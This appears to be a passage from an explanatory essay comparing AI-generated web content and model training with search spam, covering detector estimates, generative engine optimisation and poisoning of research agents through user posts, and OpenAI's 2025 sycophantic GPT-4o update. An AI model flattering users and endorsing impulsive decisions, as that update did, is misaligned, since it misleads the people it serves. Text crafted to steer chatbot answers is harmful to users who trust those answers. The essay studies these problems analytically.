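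| Study | What it counts | Date | Written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language sites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
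| He and Govindan | English sites with mostly machine-written prose | January–July 2026 | 21% |

The two estimates for all English pages differ by a factor of three, although both studies used the same detector, Open Pangram. At the setting Visokay and colleagues used, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, nearly all of them false alarms. At the stricter setting Bestvater and colleagues used at Pew, it flagged about 1%. Visokay and colleagues also corrected their estimate for false alarms and for machine-written pages that the detector missed, while Bestvater and colleagues reported the share flagged. In benchmark tests the detector missed about 27% of fully machine-written English text. Correcting Pew's 10% for misses at that rate would raise it to at most 14%, so much of the gap would remain. The stricter setting probably misses more, and Visokay and colleagues left out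 pages with little text. These differences may explain some of the remaining gap.

Detectors are better at estimating totals than at judging single pages. Pew Research Center compared Open Pangram with the same company's commercial detector on 62,370 pages. The two detectors agreed on 96% of the pages, but mostly on pages that neither flagged. The published agreement score implies that when one flagged a page, the other also flagged it only about 60% of the time. The evidence is weaker still for other languages. Open Pangram caught 36% of machine-written text in a multilingual benchmark that used models from around 2023 and left out French, Spanish and Japanese.

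Text from newer models is also harder to detect. He and Govindan relied on Binoculars, an open detector that measures how predictable a text is. It worked well on sites they had made with AI tools in 2025, but their method caught none of the 67 they made with the website builder Wix after its September 2026 overhaul. It also missed every test site written by several 2026 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so their 21% figure is a lower bound. Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a small test of new Wix posts and old human-written pages, but it would have cost over 300 times as much to run on the whole sample.

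If 35% of new text comes from models, the exponent in Hardt's formula is −0.65, and about 1% of the error remains after 1,000 rounds instead of half. The error may shrink even faster, because the 35% includes pages that a person wrote and a model polished. But the machine-written share of all pages has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

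The effect on quality is less clear. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI sites resembled each other more than other sites did (an average similarity score of 0.070, compared with 0.053) and had a much more cheerful tone. They found no significant fall in factual accuracy as the share of AI text grew, although three quarters of the Americans they surveyed thought they were seeing more errors. Their comparison covers only 33 months, so it could have missed a small decline.

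### Writing for the chatbot

Chatbots increasingly search the web before they answer and cite some of the pages they find. Writing pages to win those citations is called generative engine optimisation, or GEO. In the 2024 paper that introduced the term, Aggarwal and colleagues changed the style of web pages and measured how prominently AI answers used them. Adding quotations, statistics and citations raised a page's visibility by up to 40%. These changes can improve a page, as SEO can, but they can also make a bad page look well researched. According to *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026), researchers have since studied automatic rewriting, contests between several optimisers, and ways to detect optimised pages.

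Companies already use such methods, as the clients of the network in *GEOHunter* did. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites industry reports of firms that write to influence chatbots' recommendations. It also cites an earlier finding that about 30% of the sources in AI answers to political questions were user-generated content, such as forum posts, so someone who wants to influence those answers may not need a website.

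Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. About 16% of the sources the four services cited were AI-generated. That share is no higher than on the web as a whole, so the result shows that the services fail to filter out AI-generated sources, not that they favor them. This failure matters more for questions about medicine than for questions about baking.

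Ordinary search offers a more direct test of whether search engines favour machine-written text. He and Govindan sent 10,000 how-to queries to Bing in 2025 and found at least one mostly machine-written site in the first ten results for 44% of them. Within the top 20 results, these sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for other sites, so Bing gave them no clear advantage or penalty. In laboratory studies that He and Govindan review, neural rankers favoured machine-written text, while keyword-matching rankers did not. The Bing result suggests that other signals can offset any such preference, though it covers only one engine and one kind of query.

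Google's policy on mass-produced pages does not depend on detecting AI text. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) proposes a further defence for the answering step. Before writing its answer, the model sorts the search results into those it can rely on, those it may use only as a fallback, and those it must ignore. Like TrustRank, this method protects users only if it judges reliability by something that publishers cannot easily imitate.

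### When users approved of the wrong thing

Chatbots also learn from their users. The closest parallel in search is learning from clicks. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained the failure that May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, though each change had looked beneficial alone. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the buttons probably made the problem worse. OpenAI presented this as an early assessment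 and didn't separate the buttons' effect from that of the other changes.

The tests before launch had mostly looked good, and users who tried the new model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to launch the model based on the good results. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to give such testers' concerns more weight.

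The users' approval was a poor measure of what helped them, as Lehman had said of long visits to a video, even though they were honest and no publisher had manipulated anything. A live comparison could not reveal the mistake because it used much the same kind of approval as the training. Google relied mainly on its raters for such decisions.

### How far the comparison with search goes

Developers retrain language models more slowly than Google updates its ranking. Meta released three generations of Llama in the 14 months to April 2024, about seven months apart. At that pace, 1,000 rounds would take nearly six centuries, so the first few rounds matter more than the eventual limit. In the example with nine units of generated text for each real one, 81% of the initial error remains after ten rounds. A chatbot that searches the web reacts much faster, since a new page can affect its answers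 as soon as the index includes it. People who practise GEO can therefore learn by trial and error, as spammers do. Someone trying to influence a model's training has to wait months and may never find out which page had an effect.

In the first loop, most people who publish machine-written text want customers, advertising income or a higher rank, and are not trying to affect the next model. He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive on 80% of mostly machine-written sites in Common Crawl, compared with 60% of the others. Eighteen sites that shared an advertising account had published over 290,000 posts on subjects such as eggs, each site under the name of a single invented author. Another 32 sites carried no advertisements but linked to customers of a network that sells links to raise search rankings. Some of language models' training data is therefore a by-product of search spam, and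 a search engine that made such sites unprofitable would also clean up that data. The games between publishers are a better model of the second loop, where people do compete for a place in the answer.

A search engine can remove a bad page from its results within hours, and so can a chatbot that looks pages up. A model trained on the page has no entry to delete, so its developer can instead leave the page out of the next training set and meanwhile train the model further to correct the page's effects. OpenAI could withdraw its April update in days because it still had the previous version, but this also removed any improvements the update had made.

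Leaving out bad pages requires finding them, and a filter for machine-written text can flag human writing by mistake. At the setting Visokay and colleagues used, Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022. They estimate that AI wrote or edited 20% of bilingual pages in August 2026. If the detector catches 72% of the AI-written or AI-edited pages, about six in ten of the bilingual pages it flags are human-written. A developer who discarded every flagged page would lose the rare text that accumulation is meant to preserve, just as a search engine loses good small sites when it demotes them.

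Developers could instead select pages by domain. AI had written or edited 11.6% of pages on the most heavily linked domains, compared with 27.5% on the least linked, and around 6% on American government and university domains. Links are still useful for selecting pages, even though publishers abused them for two decades. But the most heavily linked domains hold only 2.7% of the pages, and a site with few links, such as a Swedish rabbit breeder's, may be the only source of the information on it.

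Developers of language models get outside labels by paying people to judge answers, as Google does. They can also use automatic checks that search never had, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical proof is valid. No such check can establish which page is the best result for "best headphones". Dolezal and colleagues expect the later stages of training to escape most of the effects of AI text on the web, since these stages use newly made data or feedback from environments with automatic checks. The first stage has no comparable protection, because it trains the model to predict the next word on the page, whoever wrote it.

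The analogy fails most clearly over what counts as damage. An accurate paragraph is still accurate if a machine wrote it, whereas a bought link is worthless as evidence of quality. Gerstgrasser and colleagues even used children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as their real data. The share of web text written by AI is therefore not comparable to a share of spam.

Developers can also train on Common Crawl's snapshots from before 2022, which contain almost no text from modern language models and which publishers can no longer alter. Google cannot rank today's pages by the links of 1998, but developers can keep training on old text indefinitely, although it doesn't cover anything that has happened since.

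Finally, most studies of collapse follow a single line of models, each trained on the output of the one before, while the web contains the output of many different models. Dolezal and colleagues consider it an open question whether the damage persists in such a mixture. The models' mistakes might partly cancel out where they differ, but models trained on the same web may also have mistakes in common.
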